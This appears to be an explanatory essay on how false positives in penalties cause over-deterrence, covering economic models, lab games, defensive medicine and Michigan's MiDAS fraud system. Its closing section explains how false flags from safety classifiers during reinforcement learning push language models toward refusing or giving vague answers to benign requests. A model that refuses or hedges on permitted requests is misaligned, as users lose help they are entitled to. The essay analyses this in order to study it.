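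More false positives can also lengthen the best sentence, but only when crime is extremely harmful. If a crime does 200 times as much harm as a period of mistaken imprisonment, the best sentence rises from about 1,080 periods to 1,360 when the false-positive rate goes from 5% to 6%. With a 1,080-period sentence, nearly three-quarters of innocent people are already in prison, so a longer one adds relatively few. Guerra and Nilssen regard such cases as pathological.

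Another acknowledged limitation is that people in the model don't respond to incentives, so longer sentences deter nobody, and false positives neither weaken deterrence nor discourage useful acts. The chance of arrest is also fixed. Sentence length and the chance of arrest appear in both formulas only as a product, so the authorities could offset fewer arrests with longer sentences. If arrests cost money, false positives might again reduce policing instead of the penalty.

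### How the assumptions change the answer

The table compares the best penalty with and without false positives unless otherwise noted. "Maximum" means the highest penalty the authorities can impose.

| Assumption | What the authorities can adjust | Effect on the best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| People choose only whether to offend, and those who obey still risk a mistaken fine | Penalty | Rises to restore deterrence |
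| People choose how much care to take, and more care reduces the chance of liability | Penalty | Lower than harm divided by the chance of liability |
| People can avoid mistaken penalties by giving up harmless acts | Penalty | Falls, and falls furthest when many such acts are at risk |
| People are risk neutral, and the authorities monitor behavior | Penalty and policing | Stays at the maximum |
| The same, and stronger evidence separates the guilty from the innocent better | Penalty and evidence threshold | Stays at the maximum if fines cost society nothing |
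| The authorities investigate known crimes | Penalty, policing and evidence threshold | May be below the maximum |
| Innocent people dislike the risk of a large fine | Fine and policing | May fall below the maximum |
| People dislike the risk of a long prison term | Prison term and policing | Stays at the maximum |
| Mistaken punishment has a social cost in proportion to its size | Penalty | Usually falls |
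| The same, and the authorities monitor behavior | Penalty and policing | Stays at the maximum |
| The social cost of mistaken punishment rises faster than the penalty | Penalty | Falls, and may jump as harm increases |
| Juries convict less often as the penalty rises | Penalty and policing | Below the maximum for lesser offenses, and rises with harm |
| Offenders always reoffend, and prison only keeps them off the streets | Sentence length | Falls unless crime is extremely costly or the best sentence is already zero |

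## Laboratory experiments with people

Rizzolli and Tremewan (2018) consider it nearly impossible to separate correct from wrongful convictions in real cases, so researchers have turned to the laboratory. There they can set the error rates, tell participants what they are, and observe how participants behave when small amounts of money are at stake. Most of these experiments measure whether people steal or contribute to a group, so they provide more evidence about deterrence than about chilling.

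### A theft game with mistaken fines

Rizzolli and Stanca ran a theft game with 192 undergraduates in Milan. Each student could steal €10 from another student without knowing how much that student had. Anyone whom a later check identified as a thief paid a €10 fine but kept any stolen money. The researchers varied the chance that the check would miss a thief or wrongly identify an honest student as one. In the first study, 48 students faced every combination of errors. In the second, 144 students made one decision each.

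The table shows the results for students who started with €10.

| Errors | Honest student ends with | Thief ends with | Stole (first study) | Stole (second study) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €10 | €10 | 29.2% | Not tested |
| 25% false positives and 25% false negatives | €10, or €0 if wrongly fined | €10, or €20 if missed | 77.1% | Not tested |
| 50% false negatives | €10 | €10 or €20 | 81.3% | 75.0% |
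| 50% false positives | €0 or €10 | €10 | 86.5% | 91.7% |

False positives greatly increased theft, as Png's model predicts, but the size of the increase is weak evidence about real crime. Because the fine equaled the stolen amount, theft brought no gain when there were no errors, and any error made it profitable. A thief could never end up with less than an honest student, so only a reluctance to steal deterred anyone.

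In each of the last three rows, theft was worth an extra €5 on average, yet students stole more often when the errors were false positives than when they were false negatives. The difference was marginally significant in the first study. In the second, 33 of 36 students stole under false positives, compared with 27 of 36 under false negatives.

Rizzolli and Stanca had expected this partly because people dislike risk. An honest student who may be wrongly fined could end up with nothing, and stealing removes that danger. When the errors are false negatives, an honest student has €10 for certain, and stealing only adds a chance of €20. If satisfaction rises with the square root of money, the first €10 is worth about 2.4 times as much as the next €10.

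They also considered loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. A mistaken fine leaves an honest student with less than they started with, while a thief the check misses keeps a gain. Their remaining explanation was a loss of guidance. Many people obey the law because they rely on it as a guide to what is right. Fining someone who didn't steal contradicts the rule against stealing in a way that missing a thief does not, and it may weaken people's willingness to follow the rule.

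To separate these explanations, the researchers changed how much money students started with. Some students who faced false negatives started with nothing, so they were deciding about the first €10. Some who faced false positives started with €20, so they were deciding about the second €10. If loss aversion or a loss of guidance mattered, false positives should still have led to more theft than false negatives when the same euros were at stake.

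| Euros at stake | Stole with 50% false positives | Stole with 50% false negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Between €0 and €10 | 33 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Between €10 and €20 | 28 of 36 | 27 of 36 |

The type of error made a difference of one student in each row. Rizzolli and Stanca conclude that risk aversion explains the whole gap, although a 2009 draft of their paper gave a small role to the loss of guidance. Groups of 36 are too small to rule out a modest effect, and theft can hardly increase when nearly everyone already steals. Nobody learned who had paid a fine, so the game could not reproduce the shame of a public conviction.

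Risk aversion is also an odd explanation at these stakes. If a student has €1,000 in the bank, the same square-root rule makes the first €10 worth only 0.5% more than the next €10. Risk aversion can therefore explain the gap only if the students thought about the money in the game separately from the rest of their wealth. For a fine of several thousand euros, ordinary risk aversion could produce the gap without this assumption.

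### Fines for people who don't contribute

*Judicial Error and Cooperation* (Markussen, Putterman and Tyran, 2014; published 2016) studied cooperation instead of theft. Its 390 participants, first-year economics students in Copenhagen, played a public goods game in groups of five. Each student had 20 points to keep or put into a shared account. Every point in the account returned 1.5 points to the group, split equally, so the contributor got back only 0.3.

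Students paid a fine of 60% or 80% of whatever they kept. The researchers then introduced errors at a rate of 25% or 50%. A false positive cost a student the fine for keeping all 20 points, even if they had contributed everything. A false negative canceled the fine. Both errors change the incentive to keep a point by the same amount:

| Fine | Gain from keeping a point, no errors | With 25% errors | With 50% errors |
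|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 80% | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

A purely selfish student would contribute everything if the gain from withholding points were negative, and nothing otherwise. Real students responded more gradually. With the 80% fine and no errors, they contributed 17.3 points on average. Errors reduced contributions by 23% to 42%, including under the 60% fine, which would not have made a selfish student contribute even without errors.

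False positives and false negatives reduced contributions about equally, which conflicts with the result from Milan. The one exception was the 80% fine with a 50% error rate, where students contributed 1.7 points less when the errors were false positives.

This design varied both the size of the fine and the false-positive rate. The researchers estimated that false positives reduced contributions by about 1.8 points more under the heavier fine than under the lighter one. For false negatives, the extra reduction was about half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. But only the heavier fine made contributing profitable, so it had a larger deterrent effect for errors to reduce. When both fines were prone to error, students still contributed much more under the heavier one.

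With false positives, students always earned less than in the opening round, which had no fines. How strongly this counts against error-prone fines depends on what happens to the money. In the game, fines disappeared, whereas the standard theory treats them as a transfer to the public. Under the heavier fine, students contributed roughly 10 points or more despite the errors, compared with about 8 in the opening round. If the group had received the fines, it would have earned more than in the opening round.

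Markussen and colleagues also measured how much students would pay to replace false positives with false negatives. False positives cost a contributor money, so even someone with no sense of injustice should pay to avoid them. The predicted payment for such a person ranged from 3 to 8 points, depending on the fine and the error rate. Students' average payments ranged from 3.8 to 5.5 points and were never significantly higher than predicted, so they did not pay extra to prevent injustice. Yet when asked how most others would judge each error, 58% answered "unfair" or "very unfair" for fining a full contributor, compared with 45% for sparing someone who gave nothing.

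A computer imposed these fines, and human enforcers may behave differently. Markussen and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment by Dickson, Gordon and Huber in which one player decided whom to punish. Contributions eventually fell faster when the information produced false positives, partly because the enforcers punished less often, which weakened deterrence.

### When group members punish each other

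Other enforcers punish too readily. In *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni (2010) let group members punish each other based on unreliable information. Their 192 participants in Bonn, nearly all students, played ten rounds in groups of four. After each round, they saw a figure for what each of the other members had contributed. The figure was correct 100%, 90% or 50% of the time, depending on the version of the experiment. When it was wrong, it was a random number, which could make a generous member look selfish or the reverse. Players could then spend one point to take three from another member.

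| Accuracy | Punishment available | Share of opportunities used to punish | Average contribution (out of 20) | Share of possible gains achieved, rounds 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Yes | 12.8% | 16.8 | 69% |
| 90% | Yes | 17.5% | 16.4 | 44% |
| 50% | Yes | 25.2% | 11.3 | 8% |
| 50% | No | None | 8.8 | 34% |

Players punished about twice as often when half the information was wrong, though a little less severely each time. The researchers had expected people to punish less when they were unsure. The losses from punishment outweighed the benefit of slightly higher contributions, leaving players poorer than if nobody had been able to punish. With 90% accuracy, contributions hardly changed, but the groups no longer earned significantly more than groups without punishment.

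Wrongful punishment also reduced later contributions. Players who had contributed at least the average cut their contribution by about 0.5 points for each punishment point they received, while players who had contributed less than average raised theirs by about 0.7. Grechenig and colleagues conclude that the law should require strong evidence before allowing sanctions, even if this sometimes means having no sanctions at all.

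Ambrus and Greiner (2011), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, studied false positives alone and varied the severity of punishment. In Sydney, 339 students played 50 rounds in groups of three. In each round, a player either kept 20 tokens or contributed them all, which gave each group member 10 tokens. In the version with errors, a contributor had a 10% chance of appearing to have contributed nothing, but a non-contributor never appeared to have contributed.

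Under the regular rule, each token spent on punishment took three tokens from the person punished, and nobody could lose more than they had earned from the game that round. Under the strong rule, each token took away six, and there was no such limit on losses.

| Punishment | Average contribution, no errors | With 10% false positives | Average earnings per round, no errors | With 10% false positives |
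|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 4.0 | 22.8 | 22.0 |
| Regular | 12.4 | 9.6 | 23.7 | 19.1 |
| Strong | 17.6 | 16.0 | 25.5 | 23.5 |

When the information was reliable, stronger punishment increased both contributions and earnings. With false positives, earnings were lowest under the regular rule, while the strong rule did about as well as no punishment. Earnings under the regular rule were lower than under the strong rule by a statistically significant amount, but a simple comparison found no significant difference between the regular rule and no punishment.

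The strong rule did better partly because players used it less. With false positives, giving and receiving punishment cost the average player about 5.7 tokens a round under the regular rule and 4.5 under the strong one. False positives reduced contributions by about the same amount under the strong rule as with no punishment, so severity did not make them noticeably more harmful to cooperation. The pattern in Copenhagen was different, but in both experiments the heavier penalty produced more cooperation despite the errors, as the theory predicts when people have no harmless activity to give up.

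Who decides on the punishment also matters. *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment* (2016) compared punishment by group members with punishment by a central authority. At moderate levels of error, punishment among members escalated, which badly reduced earnings but kept cooperation going for longer. Group members, unlike the central authority, often punished people who had cooperated. *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2019) found that majority voting on whom to punish led to more cooperation and higher earnings than individual punishment, with or without errors. The results from Bonn may therefore exaggerate the danger of sanctions that a court or regulator controls.

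### How offenders respond to the size of the penalty

If potential offenders ignore the size of a penalty, raising it can't make up for the deterrence lost to errors. Baumann and Friehe (2015), in *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt*, tested this in a game where one player could take money from another and a third decided whether to punish on uncertain evidence. Potential takers responded strongly to their expected chance of punishment, but not to the size of the sanction. Those deciding on punishment responded to the quality of the evidence, but not to the sanction or the harm. This conflicts with Andreoni's argument that people become less willing to convict as the penalty rises.

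Other experiments had different results. According to Markussen and colleagues, DeAngelo and Charness found in 2012 that a severe, unlikely penalty for simulated speeding deterred more people than a mild, likely one with the same expected cost. Rizzolli and Stanca describe a theft game by Schildberg-Hörisch and Strassmair in which moderate penalties led to more theft than very small ones, and only severe penalties reduced it. The moderate penalties may have led people who had refrained out of decency to treat theft as a gamble.

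### Lighter sentences and appeals

Laboratory fines are usually the same for guilty and innocent people, but real sentences may differ. In *Do Wrongfully Convicted Defendants Receive Higher Punishments?* (2020), the legal scholar Roee Sarel used American court data to compare people whom courts later exonerated with other convicted defendants. The exonerated group had received lower sentences. Among them, sentences were higher when the misleading evidence was stronger, for example because of a false confession.

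Sarel's explanation is that judges who have doubts sometimes convict but impose a lighter sentence. False positives would then weaken deterrence less than false negatives do, the opposite of the result from Milan. For example, suppose a guilty person receives a penalty of 100 and a wrongly convicted one receives 60. A false-positive rate of 10% narrows the gap between the expected penalties for guilty and innocent people by 6 instead of 10, while a false-negative rate of 10% still narrows it by 10. The evidence depends on exonerated people being typical of everyone whom courts wrongly convict, which they may not be, since exoneration often requires DNA evidence or money for a lawyer.

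Sarel (2016), in *Judicial Errors, Crime Deterrence and Appeals*, examined US federal courts from 1997 to 2013, treating a high rate of decisions upheld on appeal as a sign that trial courts made few mistakes. Crime was generally lower where more decisions were upheld, which suggests that errors weaken deterrence. But where conviction rates were very high, the relationship reversed. Sarel suggests that people stop trusting courts that convict almost everyone and uphold almost every conviction.

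Crime was also lower where appeal courts overturned more decisions themselves instead of sending cases back to the trial court. Sarel argues that sending a case back makes a mistake public without correcting it, and may keep an innocent defendant in custody for longer. These findings are less direct than a laboratory result because an upheld decision can still be wrong, and because upheld decisions cannot be used to separate the effects of false positives from those of false negatives. Sarel also mentions a 2015 laboratory experiment by Lewisch and colleagues, which indicated that adding a second court may increase deterrence. The players did not know how often the courts made mistakes.

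### Missing measures of chilling

None of these experiments measures chilling directly. In the theft game, honest students had nothing they could give up to avoid the check. In the group games, contributing was the useful act and failing to contribute was the offense, so wrongly punished players who stopped contributing began committing the offense, unlike a motorcyclist who gives up riding and does no harm.

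Newer experiments also focus on contributions. *Cooperation, Bribery, and the Rule of Law* (Freidin, Schmelz and Fischbacher, 2023) varied whether the rules protected high contributors from punishment by an official. *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation* (Duell, 2023) let players commit to punishing the whole group if cooperation fell below a target. *Information-sensitive Leviathans* (Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni, 2016) came closer to measuring withdrawal by letting players move between groups with different punishment systems. How much players favored a central authority depended on how well they could observe each other and on whether cooperative people escaped punishment. But they were choosing a set of rules, not deciding whether to give up a useful activity.

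A direct test could offer people a harmless task worth €2 that carried a 25% chance of a mistaken fine, and let them decline. A risk-neutral person would decline if the fine were €10, since the expected cost would be €2.50, but would accept if it were €5, which lowers the expected cost to €1.25. Varying the fine and the false-positive rate separately would show whether people respond only to the expected cost or are especially afraid of a large mistaken penalty.

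### Small stakes and student samples

Small stakes make that fear hard to study. Students in Milan left with between €0 and €20 and could lose only money that the researchers had just given them. The average payment in Bonn was €13.67. Such games can show that people notice errors and change their behavior, but not how a business owner responds to a small chance of bankruptcy or a doctor to the possible loss of a license. The argument that risk aversion calls for lower fines depends on losses that large.

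Most of the experiments used error rates between 10% and 50% and told participants the exact rate. Outside the laboratory, people usually have to guess the chance of a mistaken sanction, and the true rate may be far lower.

Students may also differ from the people regulators and courts usually deal with, and results can vary by place. Grechenig and colleagues note that earlier research found large differences between societies in how often people punish those who cooperate, and that such punishment was rare in Bonn. Contributors would have less reason to cooperate where such punishment is common, even if everyone had accurate information.

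## Field evidence: medicine, securities and automated fraud detection

The largest body of field evidence concerns American doctors, because many states have limited what a malpractice suit can cost them and some military patients cannot sue at all.

### What doctors report

Defensive medicine can mean turning patients away as well as ordering unnecessary tests. In May 2003, David Studdert and colleagues surveyed Pennsylvania doctors in six specialties that face many lawsuits, including neurosurgery and obstetrics. Newswise's *Defensive Medicine Widespread Among Physicians in Specialties at High Risk of Lawsuits* reports that 824 doctors (65%) replied, and 93% of them said they practiced defensive medicine.

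Of the doctors who responded, 92% ordered extra tests, performed extra diagnostic procedures or made extra referrals. This resembles the excessive care that Calfee and Craswell's model predicts. The survey also found that 42% had restricted their practice in the previous three years. Some had given up trauma surgery, and others avoided patients who had complex problems or seemed likely to sue. These restrictions are closer to chilling, because patients lose a useful service.

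The 93% is a share of doctors, so it does not measure how much care they changed. The survey also took place at an unusually bad time, just after several insurers had left Pennsylvania. Studdert explained in *Practicing defensive medicine not uncommon* that the team chose the state because malpractice claims and rising premiums had hit it hard. The percentages were far above those in earlier surveys, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Two JAMA Studies Indicate Malpractice System May Hurt Americans' Access* (2005).

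Doctors also have an interest in the answer, since evidence of defensive medicine strengthens the case for limiting lawsuits. And they may order a test for several reasons at once. Many of the Pennsylvania specialists said they also used technology to placate demanding patients or to feel more confident in their own judgment.

Still, doctors elsewhere report similar behavior. *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices*, a study of emergency doctors in Turkey, cites an estimate that about three-quarters of doctors worldwide practice some defensive medicine.

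### Patients who cannot sue

A better test compares the care of similar patients with and without the threat of a lawsuit. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) makes this comparison within the US military's health system. Active-duty service members cannot sue for malpractice if military doctors treat them on a base, but they can sue if a civilian hospital treats them. Their family members can sue wherever they receive care.

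A comparison of service members treated on and off base would also reflect other differences between military and civilian hospitals, so Frakes and Gruber used family members and retirees to measure those differences. If care on base cost 10% less than care off base for family members but 15% less for service members, the additional five percentage points would be the effect of immunity from suits. Frakes and Gruber also studied the closing of base hospitals, which moved many service members to civilian hospitals, where they could sue.

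The records covered nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) reports that, under both methods, hospital inpatients who could not sue received about 5% less care. They also had 22% less diagnostic testing. Frakes and Gruber found no evidence that these patients were more likely to die or return to the hospital, which suggests that much of the extra care given to patients who could sue had little value.

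The 5% figure is much lower than the 93% in the Pennsylvania survey, but the two are compatible if most doctors practice defensively, but only occasionally. The 5% figure may not apply to other patients, because service members are healthier than the general population and military doctors are more likely to be on salary.

The method also assumes that the other differences between military and civilian hospitals affect service members and their families equally. Those differences can be large. A later study of births, *Public and Private Options in Practice* (Frakes, Gruber and Justicz, 2023), found notably better outcomes off base, with only slightly more resources used.

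Fear of a suit can also lead to less treatment. Frakes and Gruber (2020), in *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices*, applied the same approach to about a million births and found that immunity from suits increased cesarean sections. The increase was about 4%, according to MIT News' *Moving beyond "defensive medicine"*. Gruber suggested that doctors who worry about harming a patient by intervening may intervene less. Doctors effectively earn more for cesareans, which gives them a financial reason to perform too many, and the threat of a suit may offset that incentive.

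Immunity protects careless doctors as well as careful ones, so neither study isolates the effect of mistaken liability. A doctor with immunity may drop useful precautions along with useless ones. The main evidence that the dropped care was useless comes from outcome measures such as death and readmission rates, which can miss lesser harms.

### When awards are smaller

Many states have capped damages for pain and suffering, which reduces the sanction without removing it. These caps are a rough test of whether milder penalties reduce over-deterrence, although they also lower deserved awards.

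*How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) reviews more than 100 findings on caps on malpractice damages and other malpractice reforms. The stronger studies generally found that caps reduced the number of claims, and that doctors performed fewer heart procedures, such as bypasses, and prescribed fewer antibiotics. But the results for diagnostic tests were mixed, and one study found that caps increased spending on imaging for patients in Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans.

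This is surprising, because unnecessary testing is the kind of defensive medicine that doctors report most, and testing fell sharply when patients could not sue. One possible explanation is that doctors fear the suit more than the award. Insurance usually pays the award, but the doctor still loses time, suffers stress and may lose patients' trust. Immunity removes these harms, whereas a cap leaves them in place for every suit that goes ahead. If so, lowering the official penalty has a limited effect because much of the real penalty comes from being accused.

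Caps may also weaken useful deterrence. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, studied five states that introduced caps between 2003 and 2005. Preventable adverse events in hospitals generally became more common in those states relative to states that made no such change. Some of the care doctors provide for fear of being sued therefore seems to protect patients.

Courtemanche and Garuccio nevertheless conclude that caps do not generally make patients worse off, because most studies found no clear change in outcomes. They acknowledge that imprecise data can produce such results even when caps do harm patients, and that a full assessment would count the losses of malpractice victims who receive less compensation. The Kentucky Hospital Association funded the review.

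### Whether doctors leave

If the threat of liability drives doctors out of practice, lower awards should bring some back. Daniel Kessler, William Sage and David Becker tested this by comparing changes in the number of practicing doctors from 1985 to 2001 in states that had adopted reforms to reduce awards and states that had not. Three years after a reform, a state had 3.3% more doctors than it would otherwise have had.

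Pew Charitable Trusts, which funded both this study and the Pennsylvania survey, compares the increase to the effect of raising doctors' earnings by 11%. Most of the increase came from older doctors who put off retirement and new doctors who started practicing. Few doctors moved from other states, which makes it less likely that one state gained at another's expense, though some of the new doctors might have started work elsewhere.

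Later research found less evidence that tort reform affects the supply of doctors. Texas adopted a major reform in 2003, after supporters had warned that large numbers of doctors were leaving. *Does tort reform affect physician supply?* (Hyman, Silver and colleagues, 2015) found no measurable shortage caused by lawsuits before the reform and no measurable improvement after it. *Damage Caps and the Labor Supply of Physicians* (Paik, Black and Hyman) examined all nine states that adopted caps between 2002 and 2005. It found no increase in the total number of doctors treating patients, in rural doctors or in high-risk specialists, with the possible exception of plastic surgeons. Its estimates were precise, so it is unlikely to have missed a large effect.

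The effect may depend on whether doctors can pass on the cost of liability. If patients will pay higher fees, doctors lose little income and have little reason to leave. Matsa (2007), in *Does Malpractice Liability Keep the Doctor Away?*, found that damage caps had no effect on the supply of doctors for the average resident, but increased the number of specialists in the most remote rural areas by 10 to 12%. Matsa suggests that rural doctors have higher uninsured legal costs and that their patients are more sensitive to price.

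Courtemanche and Garuccio conclude that caps increase the supply of doctors in some circumstances but not all. They warn that studies in this field rarely correct for a bias that can arise when states adopt reforms at different times. The evidence does not show a general exodus of doctors. However, a count of doctors would miss surgeons who stay in practice but stop performing risky operations, the kind of withdrawal that many doctors in the Pennsylvania survey described.

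### Share offerings

A company selling shares to the public for the first time also risks a lawsuit if the share price later falls, because investors may allege that the offering documents misled them. Under American securities law, damages depend partly on the offering price, so a company can limit them by selling its shares for less. If it sells shares at $20 and they fall to $12, investors could claim up to $8 a share. If it had sold them at $17, investors could claim only up to $5, but the company would have raised $3 less per share whether or not anyone sued.

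One of Kaplow's examples of chilling is that mistaken liability may make it more expensive to raise capital. As evidence, he cites a 2010 manuscript by Thomas Walker and colleagues on litigation risk and the underpricing of new shares.

Even a strong link between litigation risk and low offering prices would not show that companies fear mistaken suits in particular. A company that has hidden bad news has as much reason to keep its price down as an honest one, and probably more. Separating suits by their results helps only a little, because investors with a valid complaint may fail to prove it, and an honest company may settle a weak case because a trial would cost more.

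Underpricing is also an imperfect measure of the social loss. The $3 in the example goes to the new shareholders, so it is mostly a transfer. Society loses if companies with good projects raise too little money or decide not to sell shares.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to identify fraud by unemployment claimants and assess penalties. In many cases the penalty was 400% of the claim, the highest in the country, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system*. The federal minimum is 15% of the fraudulent claim, according to Ballotpedia's *Unemployment insurance fraud in Michigan*. The state also took money from people's wages and tax refunds, and it later dropped criminal charges against 186 people, according to WXYZ's *Michigan reverses 70 percent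 of fraud cases, to refund $21M*.

Part of the problem was missing information. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes a data-import fault that often caused the system to accuse people without complete information.

Another cause was that employers reported wages by the quarter and the agency averaged them over all 13 weeks. Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a week for six weeks, loses her job and lawfully claims benefits for the other seven. Averaging makes it look as if she earned about $460 every week, including the weeks when she reported no work. She could not have avoided the accusation by filling in her forms more carefully, only by not claiming benefits.

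The share of findings that the state overturned varied widely between groups of cases:

| Cases | Number | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Findings that people appealed, as of early 2016 | Not given | 92% |
| Findings by the computer alone, reviewed in 2016 | More than 20,000 | 93% |
| Findings with some staff involvement, reviewed by May 2017 | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| All findings without an appeal, final review in August 2017 | 62,784 | About 70% |

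The appeals figure comes from the state's Auditor General (Michigan Public, 2016). The 93% appears in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), and the 47.5% in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) reports that the final review covered 49,910 people.

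The lower rate for cases involving staff suggests that human checks helped, though staff may have handled different kinds of cases. Even with staff involvement, the agency reversed nearly half of the findings.

A reversal does not prove that the person was innocent. In 72% of the reversals among cases with staff involvement, the original finding relied on averaged wages, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed. The agency reversed these cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which many employers were slow to do, so some of the claimants may have worked while collecting benefits. Upheld findings may also have been wrong. The Auditor General found that many people had never received notice of the accusation, so they had no chance to answer it.

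The system gave honest people a reason not to claim, and the strength of that reason depends on the chance of a false fraud finding. Suppose someone is entitled to $5,000 in benefits, and a false finding would make them repay it all and pay another $20,000. A risk-neutral person would claim unless they thought the chance of a false finding was above 20%. With the federal minimum penalty, that threshold would be 87%. People with no savings might give up at a much lower risk, because they could not survive the loss.

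The available figures do not show whether lawful claims fell. Bridge Michigan reported in 2021 that the share of jobless residents who qualified for benefits had dropped from 40% to 27% by 2019. But the state had restricted eligibility two years before it introduced MiDAS, and mistaken denials could have lowered the share even if everyone still applied. Steve Gray, who became the agency's director in 2019, said the low rate "was baked into the system," which points to the system's design as much as to people's fear of it.

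To measure chilling, researchers would need to count people who were eligible but did not apply. They could compare workers who lost similar jobs in Michigan and in neighboring states, before and after the false accusations became widely known. They could also check whether people the state had wrongly accused were less likely to claim the next time they lost a job. Timing would matter because MiDAS also searched claims from the previous six years, and a penalty on an old claim could discourage only later claims.

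### Why the false-positive rate remains unknown

Even Michigan's review does not give the false-positive rate, because it shows only what share of accusations the state overturned. Suppose all of the roughly 44,000 reversals in the final review involved honest people. With the same share of accusations overturned, about 70%, the false-positive rate would be 4.4% if the system had checked one million honest claims and 1.1% if it had checked four million.

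Malpractice records also don't show how many of the doctors sued were innocent. Courtemanche and Garuccio cite data from 2016 to 2022 in which 31% of American doctors had faced a malpractice suit during their careers, and more than 70% of suits ended without a payment. The second figure doesn't measure the share of suits against innocent doctors, because a patient with a good case may be unable to prove it and a doctor who did nothing wrong may settle.

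The records also leave out patients who never sue. In an editorial published with the two 2005 studies, Peter Budetti pointed out that the legal system fails to compensate most avoidable injuries from medical errors. To estimate both kinds of mistake, independent experts would have to judge the care of a random sample of patients, whether or not they had sued, and compare their judgments with what happened in court. The estimate would still be approximate, because experts can disagree about what counts as reasonable care.

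### Fear and actual risk

*The practice of defensive medicine among hospital doctors in the United Kingdom* surveyed 204 doctors and found that 91% thought legal claims were increasing, but only 14% had faced one. *Health Transformation Project and Defensive Medicine Practice among Neurosurgeons in Turkey* surveyed 404 neurosurgeons. About 90% did not believe that courts could tell malpractice from complications that occur despite good care, and nearly 63% avoided high-risk procedures to reduce their risk of being sued.

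The Turkish survey is the clearest evidence here that doctors fear mistaken liability rather than liability in general. It does not show that their view of the courts is correct, or that this view caused them to avoid the procedures.

Doctors' fears may be rational even though only a small share of suits lead to a payment. A suit can be costly even for a doctor who wins it, and some specialties face many more claims than others. Frakes and Gruber note that 74% of American obstetricians and gynecologists face a claim by age 45, compared with 55% of doctors in internal medicine.

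If people overestimate the risk, a lower error rate may not reduce chilling until they notice it. The evidence on whether doctors notice malpractice reforms is limited. Courtemanche and Garuccio found one study in which reforms reduced the pressure doctors felt. Another study, with a weaker design, found little or no relationship between a state's malpractice laws and how worried its doctors were.

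## AI training: how a false flag becomes a refusal

Training software samples a language model's responses to each request many times, scores them and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Training therefore responds to how often false flags actually occur, whereas a doctor can only guess at the chance of a mistaken lawsuit. If a safety classifier sometimes flags harmless answers, and each flag lowers the score enough, refusing a harmless request scores higher on average than answering it.

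### How a penalty changes the model

Developers first train a language model to predict text and then refine it with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model based on scores for its outputs. The scores can come from a reward model that imitates human judgments, a program that checks answers against a key, or a classifier that flags content as harmful.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes one common training method. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and a reward model or program scores each one. The software subtracts the group's average from each score and, in many versions, divides the result by the spread of the scores. It then adjusts the model so that responses above the average become more likely and those below it less likely.

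Suppose someone asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. The model writes six answers and two refusals. An answer scores 1 and a refusal 0, but the classifier mistakes one answer for instructions on making a poisonous gas, and the software deducts 10 from that answer's score. The group's average is then −0.5. Both refusals score above average, so training makes them more likely. The five unflagged answers are above average by 7.5 in total, but the flagged one is 8.5 below, so on balance this group pushes the model away from answering.

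Without the false flag, the average would have been 0.75 and the push would have gone the other way. Over many groups, the result depends on how often the classifier makes this mistake and how large the penalty is for each flag.

### When refusing scores better

Let v be the value of answering a benign request, q the chance of a false flag, s the penalty and r the reward for refusing. Refusing scores better on average if

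v − qs < r

Suppose an answer is worth v = 1, a refusal is worth r = 0 and the false-flag rate is q = 5%. With a penalty of 10, answering scores 0.5 on average, so training leaves the model answering. With a penalty of 30, answering scores −0.5 on average, so training makes the model refuse. The switch comes at a penalty of 20, which is (v − r)/q. Png's careful motorcyclist likewise stays at home because the expected penalty for being wrongly found at fault is greater than the benefit of riding.

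Harmful answers have a much lower switching point. If a harmful answer also earns 1 for helpfulness, and the classifier flags 90% of such answers, any penalty above about 1.1 makes refusing score higher than answering. In this example, every penalty between about 1.1 and 20 stops the harmful answers and keeps the benign ones, so the developer gains nothing by choosing 30.

The safe range of penalties is narrower if the classifier does much worse on some topics. Suppose the 5% false-flag rate is an average of 1% on most benign requests and 41% on the tenth that mention drugs, weapons or poisons. For that tenth, the model switches to refusing at a penalty of only about 2.4. A penalty of 10 looks safe based on the average rate, but it makes the model refuse all of those requests.

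A model can also lower its risk of a flag by giving a vaguer answer instead of refusing. Suppose the vaguer answer is worth 0.7 and the classifier flags it 1% of the time. With a penalty of 10, the vague answer scores 0.6 and the full one 0.5. With a penalty of 30, the vague answer still scores 0.4, which is better than refusing. Calfee and Craswell described this kind of excessive care, and a count of refusals would miss it.

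The reward for refusing has a more direct effect than the penalty. With a 5% false-flag rate, one extra point for refusing pushes the model toward refusal as much as 20 extra points of penalty. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites a similar finding by Zong and colleagues that the reward for abstaining influenced whether models answered questions far more than the penalty for errors did.

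Some reward schemes favor refusal however small the penalty for a flagged answer is. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), on a safety classifier for the Qwen family of models, describes a scheme that gives a reward of 1 to any response the classifier judges safe and 0 to anything else. A refusal is almost always judged safe, so it scores about 1, while a benign answer averages 1 − q, where q is the chance that the classifier wrongly flags it. Refusing therefore scores better if the classifier wrongly flags any benign answers. The report warns that training for safety alone may produce a model that refuses every query.

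### When the grader marks correct answers wrong

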